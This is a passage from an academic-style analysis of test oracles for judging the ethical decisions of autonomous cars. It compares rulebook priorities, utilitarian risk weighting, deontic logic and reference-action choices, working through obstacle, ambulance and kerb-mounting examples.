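Censi and colleagues consider four trajectories, a, b, c and d, for a car that finds an obstacle in its lane (here a is a specific trajectory, not an action in general). In trajectory a, the car drives up to the obstacle and gets stuck. In b, it squeezes past without leaving its lane but comes too close to the obstacle. In c, it crosses the lane boundary and leaves enough room. In d, it does the same but takes a longer way round. In the table, 1 marks a violation.

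| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Avoiding blockage has the highest priority, and keeping the path short has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither has priority over the other.

Both b and d beat a because they don't get stuck, which matters more than their extra length or d's leaving the lane. The only difference between c and d is that c is shorter, so c beats d. Compared with c, b does worse on clearance but better on lane keeping. Both get past the obstacle, so no higher-priority rule favours either, and they are unranked. The same is true of b and d. This follows the pattern of the small-improvement argument, since c is slightly better than d, yet b is unranked against both. It shows that b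 and d don't have the same value, because if they did, c would beat b.

There are two ways to complete the priorities. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran both versions in their planning software. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle. With clearance first, the path crossed the line.

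Suppose a tester takes b as the reference and the car drives c. That trajectory fails if lane keeping comes first and passes if clearance does. If the tester compares only with b, d also passes when clearance comes first because it beats b, even though c was available and beats d whichever rule comes first. It is safer to compare the observed trajectory with all the available ones.

### Four policies for the verdict

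The table gives the verdicts on each trajectory under four policies when all four are available (our own working).

| Policy | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass unless an available option beats it | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Inconclusive if nothing beats it but some option is unranked against it | fail | inconclusive | inconclusive | fail |
| Pass only if every completion puts it first | fail | fail | fail | fail |
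| Force a total order (here, lane keeping first) | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The first policy suits Censi and colleagues' view that a gap leaves engineers free to decide matters nobody cares about. It risks passing an action that should fail, because a priority that somebody forgot to write down looks the same as one left open on purpose. A company that wants an easy test also has a reason to leave many priorities open.

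Judging one step at a time makes wrong passes more likely. Suppose a car has planned c and then switches to b. The two are unranked, so the switch passes. Later the car switches from b to d, which are also unranked, so this passes too. The car ends up on d, which is worse than its original plan c, although no single step failed. The oracle has to compare the finished trajectory with every option available at the start.

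Reporting an inconclusive verdict avoids taking sides, but it means that no trajectory in the obstacle example can pass, however well the car drives. Inconclusive verdicts also make totals ambiguous. If 60 runs pass, 10 fail and 30 are inconclusive (illustrative figures), the share of acceptable runs could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Leaving the inconclusive runs out of the total would give 86% and hide that range, so the tester should publish all three counts.

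Requiring every completion to agree protects best against wrong passes, but at this obstacle the car receives a fail verdict whatever it does. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the oracle is badly incomplete. It would still work in the free-space version of the ambulance example, where one option is best under any priorities.

A forced total order always gives an answer, but it can produce both wrong passes and wrong failures, and the test report won't show which verdicts rest on an arbitrary choice. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, uses one such method. A rule with m rules below it in priority gets the weight 2ᵐ, and a trajectory's "error value" is the sum of the weights of the rules it violates. Violating one rule therefore always adds more to the error value than violating every rule below it.

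The method does less well with rules that have no priority over each other. If we leave out path length, which a car can't simply obey or violate, the weights in the obstacle example are 4 for blockage and 1 each for lane keeping and clearance. Trajectories b and c then both score 1, so the method treats an unranked pair as equal. If we add a minor rule that ranks below clearance but not below lane keeping, such as not splashing pedestrians, and none of the trajectories violates it, the weight of clearance doubles to 2. Now c beats b (our arithmetic), although nobody has decided that clearance matters more than lane keeping.

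A tester can choose a different policy for each gap in the rulebook. If the rulebook does not rank passing closer to the car on the left against passing closer to the one on the right, both options can pass. If it does not prioritize between a dog and a parked car, the tester can return an inconclusive verdict and refer the case to the stakeholders in the review loop, whose answer can become a new priority. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority between unranked rules, or a new rule below all the others, never reverses an existing ranking of trajectories. A car that failed because another trajectory ranked above its own will therefore still fail, but a car that passed under the first policy may no longer pass. Adding a rule higher up is not guaranteed to preserve existing rankings.

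The car itself cannot return an inconclusive verdict, because it has to act. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a software agent that ranks ethical principles by seriousness and uses the ranking to choose among plans when all of them raise ethical objections. If harming people ranks above damaging property, the agent chooses the plan that damages property. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues formally verified that the agent picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. Such a proof requires access to the agent's program and doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true, so a verified agent could still hit a pedestrian it had mistaken for a shadow.

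### Pareto dominance, priorities and weights

If an action's value is a list of numbers, as Akintunde and colleagues suggest for difficult domains, the tester needs a way to compare lists.

Pareto dominance requires the least agreement. One list dominates another if it is no worse in any entry and better in at least one. A rulebook with no priorities reduces to Pareto dominance, which ranks few actions. In the obstacle example, c still dominates d, but nothing dominates a, because a has the shortest path. So under the first policy, the car that gets stuck behind the obstacle would pass the test.

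Lexicographic order, the strict ordering that put people hit before ambulances blocked and cars damaged, instead makes any two actions comparable. A rulebook does the same if it ranks every pair of its rules.

A weighted sum multiplies each entry by its importance and adds the results. Both Wongpiromsarn and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describe weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank. Under Censi and colleagues' ranking rule, however, rules of equal rank give only Pareto dominance, and somebody still has to choose the weights. In the obstacle example, b and c tie if clearance and lane keeping have equal weights, and b then wins because its path is shorter. Doubling the weight of clearance puts c first.

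The methods differ most over compromises. A fifth trajectory might cross the line a little and pass slightly too close, violating each rule by 0.4 (an illustrative figure). Many drivers would choose it. No other option beats it, so it passes under the first policy. Yet neither completion of the priorities ranks it first, because b fully satisfies lane keeping and c fully satisfies clearance. A weighted sum with equal weights ranks it first, with a total of 0.8 against 1 for b and for c.

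If the violations were 0.6 each, no choice of weights would rank the compromise first, because b or c would always have a lower total. A tester who tries every set of weights and fails any action that never ranks first would therefore fail the compromise, even though no other action beats it in the partial order.

### What happens to the tolerance

The tolerance ε limits the shortfall, which is a single number. Two trajectories compared under a rulebook may differ by 3 seconds of speeding, 20 centimetres of clearance and 400 joules of impact, which can't be added into a single shortfall. As with lists of values, the tester needs a separate tolerance for each rule, and it matters how they apply these tolerances.

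Suppose, as an illustration, that clearance comes first and path length second, and the tester ignores differences in clearance of up to 10 centimetres. Trajectory x keeps full clearance and is 52 metres long. Trajectory y comes 8 centimetres too close and is 51 metres long, and z comes 16 centimetres too close and is 50 metres long. The clearances of x and y differ by too little to count, so y beats x because it is shorter. For the same reason, z beats y. But the clearances of x and z differ by 16 centimetres, so x beats z. Every trajectory loses to another, so an oracle that compares the car's choice with all the other options fails the car whichever trajectory it takes.

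Wongpiromsarn's method avoids such circles by giving each rule a fixed threshold γ and counting its violation as max(ρ − γ, 0), where ρ is the estimated risk of violating the rule. A planner uses this estimate to compare trajectories before it knows how other road users will react. After a test the outcome is known, so the tester can use the measured violation for ρ. With γ at 10 centimetres, the violations of x, y and z become 0, 0 and 6 centimetres. Now y ranks above x, and both rank above z. Wongpiromsarn proves that the result is always a pre-order, so no circle can arise.

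A fixed threshold allows a small violation even when the car could easily have avoided it, whereas ε measures how far the car fell short of the best it could have done. Under the threshold, a car that always passes cyclists 9 centimetres too close on an otherwise empty road would satisfy the clearance rule.

Some planner comparisons already use a tolerance for each rule. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares two planning methods on five strictly ordered rules, from avoiding collisions down to keeping the lane. With a tolerance of 0.001 on each rule, the methods tied in 117 of 150 scenarios, and in most scenarios both satisfied every rule. A test meant to distinguish between two cars needs harder scenarios, or it will mostly report ties.

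### Pass or fail by searching for something better

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built the closest thing to a working oracle of this kind. They removed the gaps in the ranking of rules by requiring that, for any two rules, either one outranks the other or both have equal priority. Their program takes a recorded or hand-drawn trajectory and fails it if a search finds a better one that the vehicle could physically have driven.

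The demonstration of this method uses three scenarios and eight rules, with violations scored from 0 to 1. In the first scenario, the drawn trajectory broke only the minimum speed rule, with a score of 0.682. It failed because the program found an alternative on the same road that scored 0.539. In the third, the drawn trajectory violated lane keeping by 0.025 and clearance from moving vehicles by 0.01. The alternative satisfied the clearance rule but drove very slowly, violating minimum speed by 0.742. It still ranked higher because clearance has priority over minimum speed, so the drawn trajectory failed. The drawn trajectory in the second scenario also failed, so the demonstration has no example of a pass.

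Xiao and colleagues warn that their procedure fails a trajectory if the search finds even a slightly better one, which could produce too many failures. They suggest a "Provisional Pass" that would lead to further investigation. The procedure can also wrongly pass a car if the search misses a better trajectory. It compares only the most important rules that each trajectory violates. If two cars come equally close to a pedestrian and one also breaks the speed limit, a lower-priority rule, the method treats them as equivalent. Censi and colleagues' ranking rule would rank the car that kept to the limit higher.

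### Do people rank trajectories this way?

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, compared a rulebook with human preferences. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios, with several ways for a car to drive through each, and showed pairs of videos to 65 annotators recruited online, who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. For each pair, the annotators picked the video that showed more reasonable driving. The researchers collected 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. Experts who had not seen the data wrote the rulebook's 14 rules.

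The rulebook did not rank 118 pairs, or 7%. Most of these were choices between passing too close on the left and too close on the right. In others, neither car violated any rule. Those pairs should not be counted as unranked, because Censi and colleagues define two such trajectories as equivalent. An oracle that reported them as inconclusive would withhold a pass from a car that had violated no rule.

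On the pairs it ranked, the rulebook agreed with the crowd 78.9% of the time. A random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the answers, reached 82.3%. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's overall ranking 84.1% of the time, so neither method was far below the typical annotator. When the researchers used a small decision tree to fill the rulebook's gaps, agreement was 86.8% on pairs where the annotators were nearly unanimous and 57.4% where they were almost evenly split.

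An even split among annotators is weak evidence that two trajectories cannot be ranked. Half the annotators may firmly prefer one and half the other, or all of them may be guessing. Because they had to pick one video, their answers don't distinguish these cases. Adding a third option, "neither is more reasonable", and then a second round with one video slightly improved would make the study a test of the small-improvement argument.

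Two pairs show a drawback and a benefit of strict priorities. In the first, a car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gives priority to staying on the correct side, but all 14 annotators preferred the car that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below a threshold, much as Wongpiromsarn later did. In the second pair, which matters most, the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle. The random forest agreed with people more often overall, but here it ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome, which the rulebook rules out.

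*ScenicRules* uses the same data. Chang and colleagues sorted 19 rules into seven groups and set priorities between the groups. This cuts the number of pairs to decide on from 171 to 21, plus any within the groups (our arithmetic). The rulebook they tested left out the groups for progress and passenger comfort, and matched the crowd's preferences 80.9% of the time. Choosing a separate order of groups for each scenario raised this to about 86%, but the gain may be smaller on new data because they fitted each order to the preferences recorded for that scenario.

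Some of the disagreement may arise because the clearance rule measures only distance, so it treats a car that drives too close to someone the same as a car that someone walks up to. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook favoured changing lanes to keep a distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had created the problem.

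Censi and colleagues had already tried putting responsibility into the priorities. The result was worrying, because ranking fault above harm protects the company from blame but leads to a harder crash. In their simulation, a collision was unavoidable. When the planner treated all collisions alike, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit a vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When it put avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit, at a higher speed, the vehicle coming the wrong way.

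Chang and colleagues also used their rules to look for failures in two simple driving programs, one that follows a set path and one trained by reinforcement learning. They counted a run as a failure if it violated any rule. In everyday traffic without pedestrians, the path-following program failed in 76.6% of runs and the trained one in 96.9%. In scenarios based on real collision reports, every failure rate was above 92%. Some of these runs no doubt involved bad driving, but a car that leaves its lane to avoid a crash also counts as failing. Helou and colleagues found that only about 4% of their simulated drives violated no rule. None of the 19 rules requires the car to give way to an ambulance, so a tester would have to add that duty and decide where it ranks.

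## The utilitarian oracle: a value for the consequences

A utilitarian would rank the duty to give way by comparing what happens to everyone involved when a car gives way and when it doesn't. Akintunde and colleagues therefore propose a utilitarian template in which Obj takes an action and the environment in which the car performs it, and returns the value of the effects.

They expect this value to be a weighted sum of the effects on everyone in the environment, for example on their happiness. In the ambulance example, the sum covers the people in the car, those in other vehicles, other road users and the patient. If uᵢ is the effect of action a on person i, and wᵢ is the weight of that effect, then

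Obj(a, env) = w₁u₁(a, env) + w₂u₂(a, env) + …

The oracle accumulates these values over the whole sequence of actions in the trace and compares the total with that of the ideal sequence. The car passes if

Obj(ideal sequence after p, env) − Obj(observed sequence after p, env) ≤ ε

This catches both faults that the deontological oracle missed because it evaluated only the last action: the collision with the cyclist and the delay that let the free space fill up. The oracle in Mousavi's slides takes the same two inputs but evaluates only the last action, so it lacks this advantage.

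### Conditional rules with numbers attached

The slides give killing a value of −100 in every environment, and giving way a value of +10 if it doesn't damage other cars. A utilitarian can accept that every death counts the same, but this scheme treats "kill" as a single action with a single value, so killing five people scores the same as killing one. Giving way scores 10 however ill the patient is, and the scheme leaves out the death of a patient whose ambulance was blocked by the car.

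Suppose the car can make way for the ambulance only by denting a door. It then loses the 10 points, and the slides give no other value for this case. If missing values count as 0, making way scores the same as blocking the ambulance, so a car that blocks it to avoid the dent passes even if the patient dies.

If a function is utilitarian, its value should change when the consequences change, even if the description of the action stays the same. The sample values mostly don't. They work like Ganascia's default rules (don't kill, and give way unless you would damage a car) with numbers attached. A rule utilitarian might defend these rules by arguing that following them does the most good. But well-being would then be calculated before the test, and the oracle would only check whether the car had followed the rules.

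### Mounting the kerb

Suppose the car can clear the lane only by mounting the kerb, which carries a 1% risk of killing a pedestrian, while blocking the ambulance lowers the patient's chance of survival by 3 percentage points (all figures are illustrative). If a life counts for 100 and nothing else matters, mounting the kerb has an expected value of −1 and blocking has one of −3. Mounting is therefore the reference action, and blocking, which scores 2 lower, fails at any tolerance below 2.

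The oracle could instead judge by what actually happens. The table shows our calculation of the outcomes for 10,000 runs, assuming the two risks are independent.

| What would happen | Runs | Value of mounting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither choice kills anyone | 9,603 | 0 | 0 |
| Only mounting kills someone | 97 | −100 | 0 |
| Only blocking kills someone | 297 | 0 | −100 |
| Either choice kills someone | 3 | −100 | −100 |

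In 97 runs, a car that mounts the kerb kills a pedestrian, whereas staying where it was would have done no harm. The car falls short by 100 and fails, although it made the same choice on the same information as in all the other runs. A car that blocks the ambulance makes the worse choice every time but still passes in 9,703 runs.

The two ways of judging agree on average. The average shortfall is 0.97 for mounting and 2.97 for blocking, so the difference is again 2. However, a tester would need roughly 400 simulated runs of each choice to distinguish that difference clearly from chance.

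It matters that the tester averages the shortfalls and doesn't just count the verdicts. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor with three drugs. One is certain to bring partial relief. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and the other would kill her, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should obviously prescribe the first drug, even knowing it won't turn out to be the best of the three.

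In a driving version, a car in thick smoke could swerve left or right to let an ambulance through, but somebody is standing on one side and the car can't detect which. It could also squeeze straight ahead and scrape a parked car, which always has a cost of 1. If the oracle judges actual outcomes with a tolerance below 1, a car that scrapes fails every run, because one of the swerves would have harmed nobody. A car that swerves blindly passes half the time. The average shortfall is 1 for scraping and 50 for swerving, which correctly ranks scraping as the better choice.

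Expected value is the better standard for testing decisions, but someone has to supply the probabilities. As with default rules, the tester must choose between what the car could infer from its percepts, p, and what the simulator contained. The template is ambiguous on this point, because "env" could mean the actual state of the street or the range of states consistent with the percepts.

### Whose welfare, and with what weight

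Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested what happens when a planner leaves some people out of its risk calculation. They simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merging lanes and on a highway. An "egoistic" planner minimised only the risk from the car's own perspective, an "altruistic" one minimised only the risk from the perspectives of other road users, and a "collective" one minimised the average of the two.

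Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner produced the most risk overall. It put the car in considerable danger but didn't consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did. A tester who leaves the car's passengers out of the sum, perhaps to avoid favouring the customer, could therefore choose a reference action that is worse for people overall. The percentages may not carry over to real traffic, because the other vehicles didn't react to the car and the researchers set by hand how well each could predict its movements.

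The weights are equally unsettled. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) also use a weighted sum, but include attributes that aren't consequences, such as whether the car's action is legal. They asked 100 people, all under 35 and recruited on campus, how relevant each attribute was in various traffic scenarios. The ratings for physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car differed significantly between life-or-death situations and ordinary driving, so they conclude that the weights may have to change with how critical the situation is.

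Weights that change with the situation would distort the comparison made by an oracle that subtracts one total from another. From the same starting point, one sequence of actions may lead to an emergency and another may avoid it. If each total uses the weights for its own situation, part of the difference comes from the change of weights rather than from what happened to anyone. A tester can prevent this by fixing the weights at the start of the run and using them for both sequences.

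### When to stop counting

A simulation of the kerb case might end once the ambulance has passed, but the patient recovers or dies later, in hospital. If the oracle counts only what happens in the simulation, it leaves out the patient's loss. Blocking the ambulance then scores 0 and mounting the kerb scores −1, which reverses the verdict. To include the patient, the tester needs to estimate how much each second of delay lowers the chance of survival.

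The length of the test also matters because shortfalls add up. With a tolerance of 1, a car that falls short by an illustrative 0.01 every minute passes a one-hour test but fails a two-hour test. Dividing the total shortfall by the length of the test removes this effect but can hide a disaster. If a death counts as a shortfall of 100, one death in 10,000 minutes of driving (about a week) also averages 0.01 a minute, so the oracle would give both cars the same verdict.

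Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, give three ways to turn the values of single steps, v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, into the value of a whole run that never ends:

- the minimum, which is the value of the worst step
- the discounted sum, v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1
- the long-run average of the values

The minimum suits a quantity such as the time left before a collision, where the closest call matters most, but it does not reflect how many close calls there were. In a discounted sum, later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9 per second, a death one minute from now counts for 0.18 instead of 100 (our arithmetic), which is less than a 1% risk of killing someone immediately. Discounting is therefore a poor way to value the harm to an ambulance patient, who suffers the effects of a delay later. A single death has no effect on the long-run average of an endless run.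 For tests of finite length, a tester could report the total shortfall per hour together with the largest shortfall at any one step.

### Judging the act or the rule

The template applies act utilitarianism, and a rule utilitarian can reach a different verdict. Suppose that when cars estimate the risk of mounting a kerb at 1%, the true risk averages 4%. In a run where the risk really is 1%, the act-utilitarian oracle passes a car that mounts the kerb. But a rule that lets cars mount whenever their estimate is below 3% would produce an average disutility of 4 each time, compared with 3 for blocking. A rule utilitarian would therefore prefer a rule against mounting and fail the car.

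The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. His criticism has some force against a tester who knows the true risk, but less against the rule itself, because the car can't tell when its estimate is wrong. The rule-based version needs a much larger Env, since the tester has to model every car that would follow the rule and how pedestrians would respond.

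### Who bears the risk

The total expected harm doesn't show how that harm is spread across people. Suppose one trajectory exposes a cyclist to a risk of 8 in 10,000 and three other people to none, while another exposes all four to a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 each. The totals are 8 and 10 in 10,000, so the utilitarian oracle ranks the first trajectory higher. The cyclist could object that nobody asked them to carry the risk for everyone else. A utilitarian might answer that such risks even out over many journeys, but they don't even out for someone who always cycles.

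Engineers have tried to account for this objection in planning software. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many trajectories and calculates the risk each one poses to each road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate harm from US crash data, using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. They leave out age, gender and property damage.

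The planner sets aside any trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. It then scores the remaining ones for comfort, progress and risk. The cost of risk is

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk, which is the utilitarian part. J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users, and J_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger. An oracle could use −J as the value of a trajectory. In the cyclist example, the first trajectory has a J_B of 2 and a J_E of 4, and the second has a J_B of 2.5 and a J_E of 0. With equal weights, these two terms favour the second trajectory, which spreads the risk.

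Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version, which counted only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risks to the car were similar. However, people outside the car suffered about as much harm in simulated collisions with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model.

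Their formula can favour putting one person at greater risk without helping anyone else, and for an oracle this flaw matters more than the modest results. Suppose a car with one passenger overtakes a cyclist. On one trajectory, the passenger's risk is 0 and the cyclist's is 4 in 10,000. On another, both have a risk of 4 in 10,000. The average rises from 2 to 4, but the difference falls from 4 to 0. With equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their simulations, the sum falls from 6 to 4 (our arithmetic, assuming the worst possible harm is the same), so the formula favours the second trajectory. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

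Squaring each person's risk before adding would avoid the problem. In the example with the passenger and cyclist, the sums are then 16 and 32, so the pointless extra risk counts against the second trajectory. In the example with four people, the sums are 64 and 25, which still favours spreading the risk. Squaring gives priority to people at high risk without rewarding equality for its own sake.

The responsibility term also needs repair, because in the 2022 text J_B is an average but J_R is a sum. With four road users, J_B adds a quarter of each person's risk. If one person's responsibility is 0.5, J_R subtracts half of that person's risk, so the two terms together reward the planner for endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues intended the opposite, and dividing J_R by the number of road users would restore the intended effect. They left J_R out of their simulations because the simulated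 road users couldn't react to the car.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses Geisslinger's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm to train a driving program. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner calculates risk only from the car's side. For example, a driver who cannot see a car approaching in their blind spot may be in more danger than that car calculates. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report a published criticism that the planner's ethical principles can conflict directly in some scenarios.

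These planners count only the risk of a collision with the car. A car that stays in its lane may collide with nobody, so none of the planners would help the patient in the ambulance. An oracle for this example also has to count the harm caused by delay.

### Deriving obligations from values

Utilitarian values can also produce duties. Dominance act utilitarianism, a logic the philosopher John Horty set out in 2001, derives what an agent ought to do from the values of possible futures. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply it to driverless cars.

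The logic represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete branch is a history, h, and has a value. An action is a set of histories, namely those that remain possible once the car has taken it. The set usually has more than one member because the car doesn't control everything that happens next. The choices of the other road users make up the background state, S. Action K′ is at least as good as action K if

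Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every S, every h in K ∩ S and every h′ in K′ ∩ S

An action K′ dominates an action K if, whatever the others do, the worst result of K′ is at least as good as the best result of K, but not vice versa. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The car ought to see to it that A is true if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose that, in one fixed background state, one action can lead to histories worth 2 or 6 and another to histories worth 4 or 5. The first action could turn out better or worse than the second, so neither dominates and both are optimal. If only one of them clears the lane, the car has no obligation to clear it. Likelihood makes no difference, so the two actions would remain unranked even if the first led to 6 nine times out of ten, for an expected value of 5.6.

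The kerb case has the same structure. Mounting the kerb may kill the pedestrian or no one, and blocking may kill the patient or no one. Both actions are optimal, so the car may do either. Its only duty is to ensure what both actions guarantee, for example that its choice doesn't kill both the pedestrian and the patient. Dominance is cautious and avoids disputes about probabilities, but almost every action on a busy road could end badly, so dominance will often impose no useful duty.

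Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a successor, Expected Act Utilitarian logic, which uses expected value, so the tester again needs the probabilities. With the figures above, mounting the kerb is the only optimal action under this logic, so the car ought to do it.

### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the earlier logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Intel's Mobileye division proposed for driverless cars. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. According to the proposal, there would be no accidents if every car followed them. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car, not for those between two other cars.

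Yet a car can help cause an accident without touching anyone. If it brakes repeatedly, the driver behind has to brake too, and the next driver may run into them. Let φ be an accident of this kind. In the logic, a car deliberately sees to φ if its action guarantees φ and φ wasn't inevitable. It refrains from seeing to φ if it deliberately sees to it that it doesn't deliberately see to φ. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining. But in Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so RSS allows a car to facilitate other people's accidents.

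The conclusion depends on how the RSS rules are formalised. The formalisation omits two rules as too vague, one of which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Read broadly, that rule would forbid some of what the formalisation permits. The formal definition also requires the car's action to guarantee the accident, whereas erratic braking only makes one more likely. A utilitarian can make the same criticism without the logic, because the welfare of the people in the other two cars counts towards total utility. A tester who takes an oracle from RSS should therefore add scenarios in which the car under test is undamaged but other cars collide.

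### Having an obligation and meeting it

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that checks which obligations a car's controller has. The program takes a model of the controller, with states such as "on the highway", actions that lead from one state to another, and a weight for each transition. For every available action, it calculates the best and worst values that could follow. An action is optimal unless some other action's worst value is higher than its own best value. The program then checks whether every optimal action guarantees A.

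They applied it to a controller for joining and leaving highways that Alain Girault published in 2004. Girault had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses the controller. They confirmed that the car could join the highway, could reach its exit within four steps and had at least one possible future without a collision. But in nearly every state the controller had no obligation to avoid collisions, because in this logic a car can be obliged to ensure only what it can guarantee alone, and another driver could always run into it.

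They then changed the model so that the other car usually avoided collisions, and gave a high weight to yielding. Yielding became the only optimal action in one state where a collision was possible, and the car became obligated not to collide at the next step. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, this obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. They also imagined the car as an ambulance that sometimes had to leave the highway early. Weights that favoured courteous driving could take away its permission to exit early.

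These results depend heavily on the weights because this method derives a car's obligations from its controller's own weights. A company whose weights reward pushing ahead can therefore produce a car that has no duty to yield and meets all its obligations by pushing ahead. An independent tester should derive the obligations from the stakeholders' values instead.

Checking the model also can't establish what the car will do because, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress, having an obligation is different from meeting it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) narrows this gap by building an obligation into training, so that a program improves at its task only in ways that respect it. Even then, the result holds for a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings, which may omit a dirty camera or a slow brake. A test provides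 a trace of what the vehicle did, which the oracle can check against the obligation.

The tester has to decide at what point in the trace to work out the car's duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that a duty to bring something about at the next step carries over to that step if the car acts optimally. If it doesn't, the duty may lapse, because the optimal actions from its new position may no longer include what it should have done. An oracle that recalculates the duties after every step could therefore excuse a car that missed its chance to make way. The tester should keep a record of the duties from the start of the run, even after the car has made them impossible to fulfil.

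A good outcome isn't enough for a pass either. If a car doesn't yield and the other driver brakes just in time, the trace contains no collision. But the car had a duty to see to it that there was none, and its action didn't guarantee that. To detect the breach, the tester has to rerun the scenario with a driver who doesn't brake.

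## The reference action and the tolerance

The deontological and utilitarian oracles both compare what the car did with an ideal. In the ambulance example, the ideal was easy to find because the car had two options and each had a value. A car on a simulated street has many options, and the tester has to decide which ones to consider before looking for the best.

### Which options count

The widest reasonable set of options is everything the vehicle could physically do, given its speed, its brakes and the space around it. Xiao and colleagues searched this set for better trajectories. The narrowest set is the options that the car's own software evaluated. An outside tester usually can't see that list, and using it would reward poor software. If the software never evaluates leaving the lane, staying in it is the best of its options, and the car passes the test even though the ambulance has to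 wait.

The physical set can be too large. It may include squeezing between two lorries with two centimetres to spare on each side, or swerving the instant the radio message arrives. A car that falls short of such a reference has done nothing wrong. The tester can shrink the set by requiring a safety margin and by giving the reference the same reaction time as the car, for example half a second.

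Some options are physically open to the car but can't be detected by any of its sensors, such as pulling into a wide enough gap behind a hedge. Whether that can be the ideal action depends on which facts the tester uses.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, in a roadside space that looks free to the car's sensors. Based on the car's percepts, pulling over breaches no duty and is the reference action. But if the reference action is based on what was actually on the street, it is blocking the ambulance, because pulling over means hitting the pedestrian. Using the paper's values of −2 for hitting a person and −1 for blocking, and 0 for pulling into free space, we derive the following verdicts for any tolerance below 1.

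| What the car does | Judged by the percepts | Judged by the street |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls over and hits the pedestrian | pass (shortfall 0) | fail (shortfall 1) |
| Stays and blocks the ambulance | fail (shortfall 1) | pass (shortfall 0) |

Philosophers call an action subjectively right if it is best given the agent's evidence, and objectively right if it is best given all the facts. Here the car that hit somebody did what was subjectively right.

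A tester can use both standards to locate a fault. Splitting the first standard in two helps, because a percept is raw input, such as a camera image, that the software still has to interpret. If the image shows the pedestrian's legs under the van and the software misses them, the evidence was available but the car didn't use it.

| Judged by the software's own picture | Judged by the sensor data | Judged by the street | Where to look |
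|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | fail | the sensors, or bad luck |
| pass | fail | fail | perception software |
| fail | fail | fail | decision software |
| fail | pass | pass | decision software, saved by luck |

The last row describes a car that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and drives into it anyway. The car hits nobody, so a tester who looks only at the outcome would not notice how bad the decision was.

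A tester can't see from outside what the software perceives, but can sometimes supply that information directly. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, tested Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with a simulator that gave it perfect data about every object nearby. Any bad decision then had to come from the parts of the software that run after perception. Running the same scenario twice, once with simulated sensors and once with perfect data, would show whether perception changes the decision. This requires a vehicle that accepts such data, which a company may not provide.

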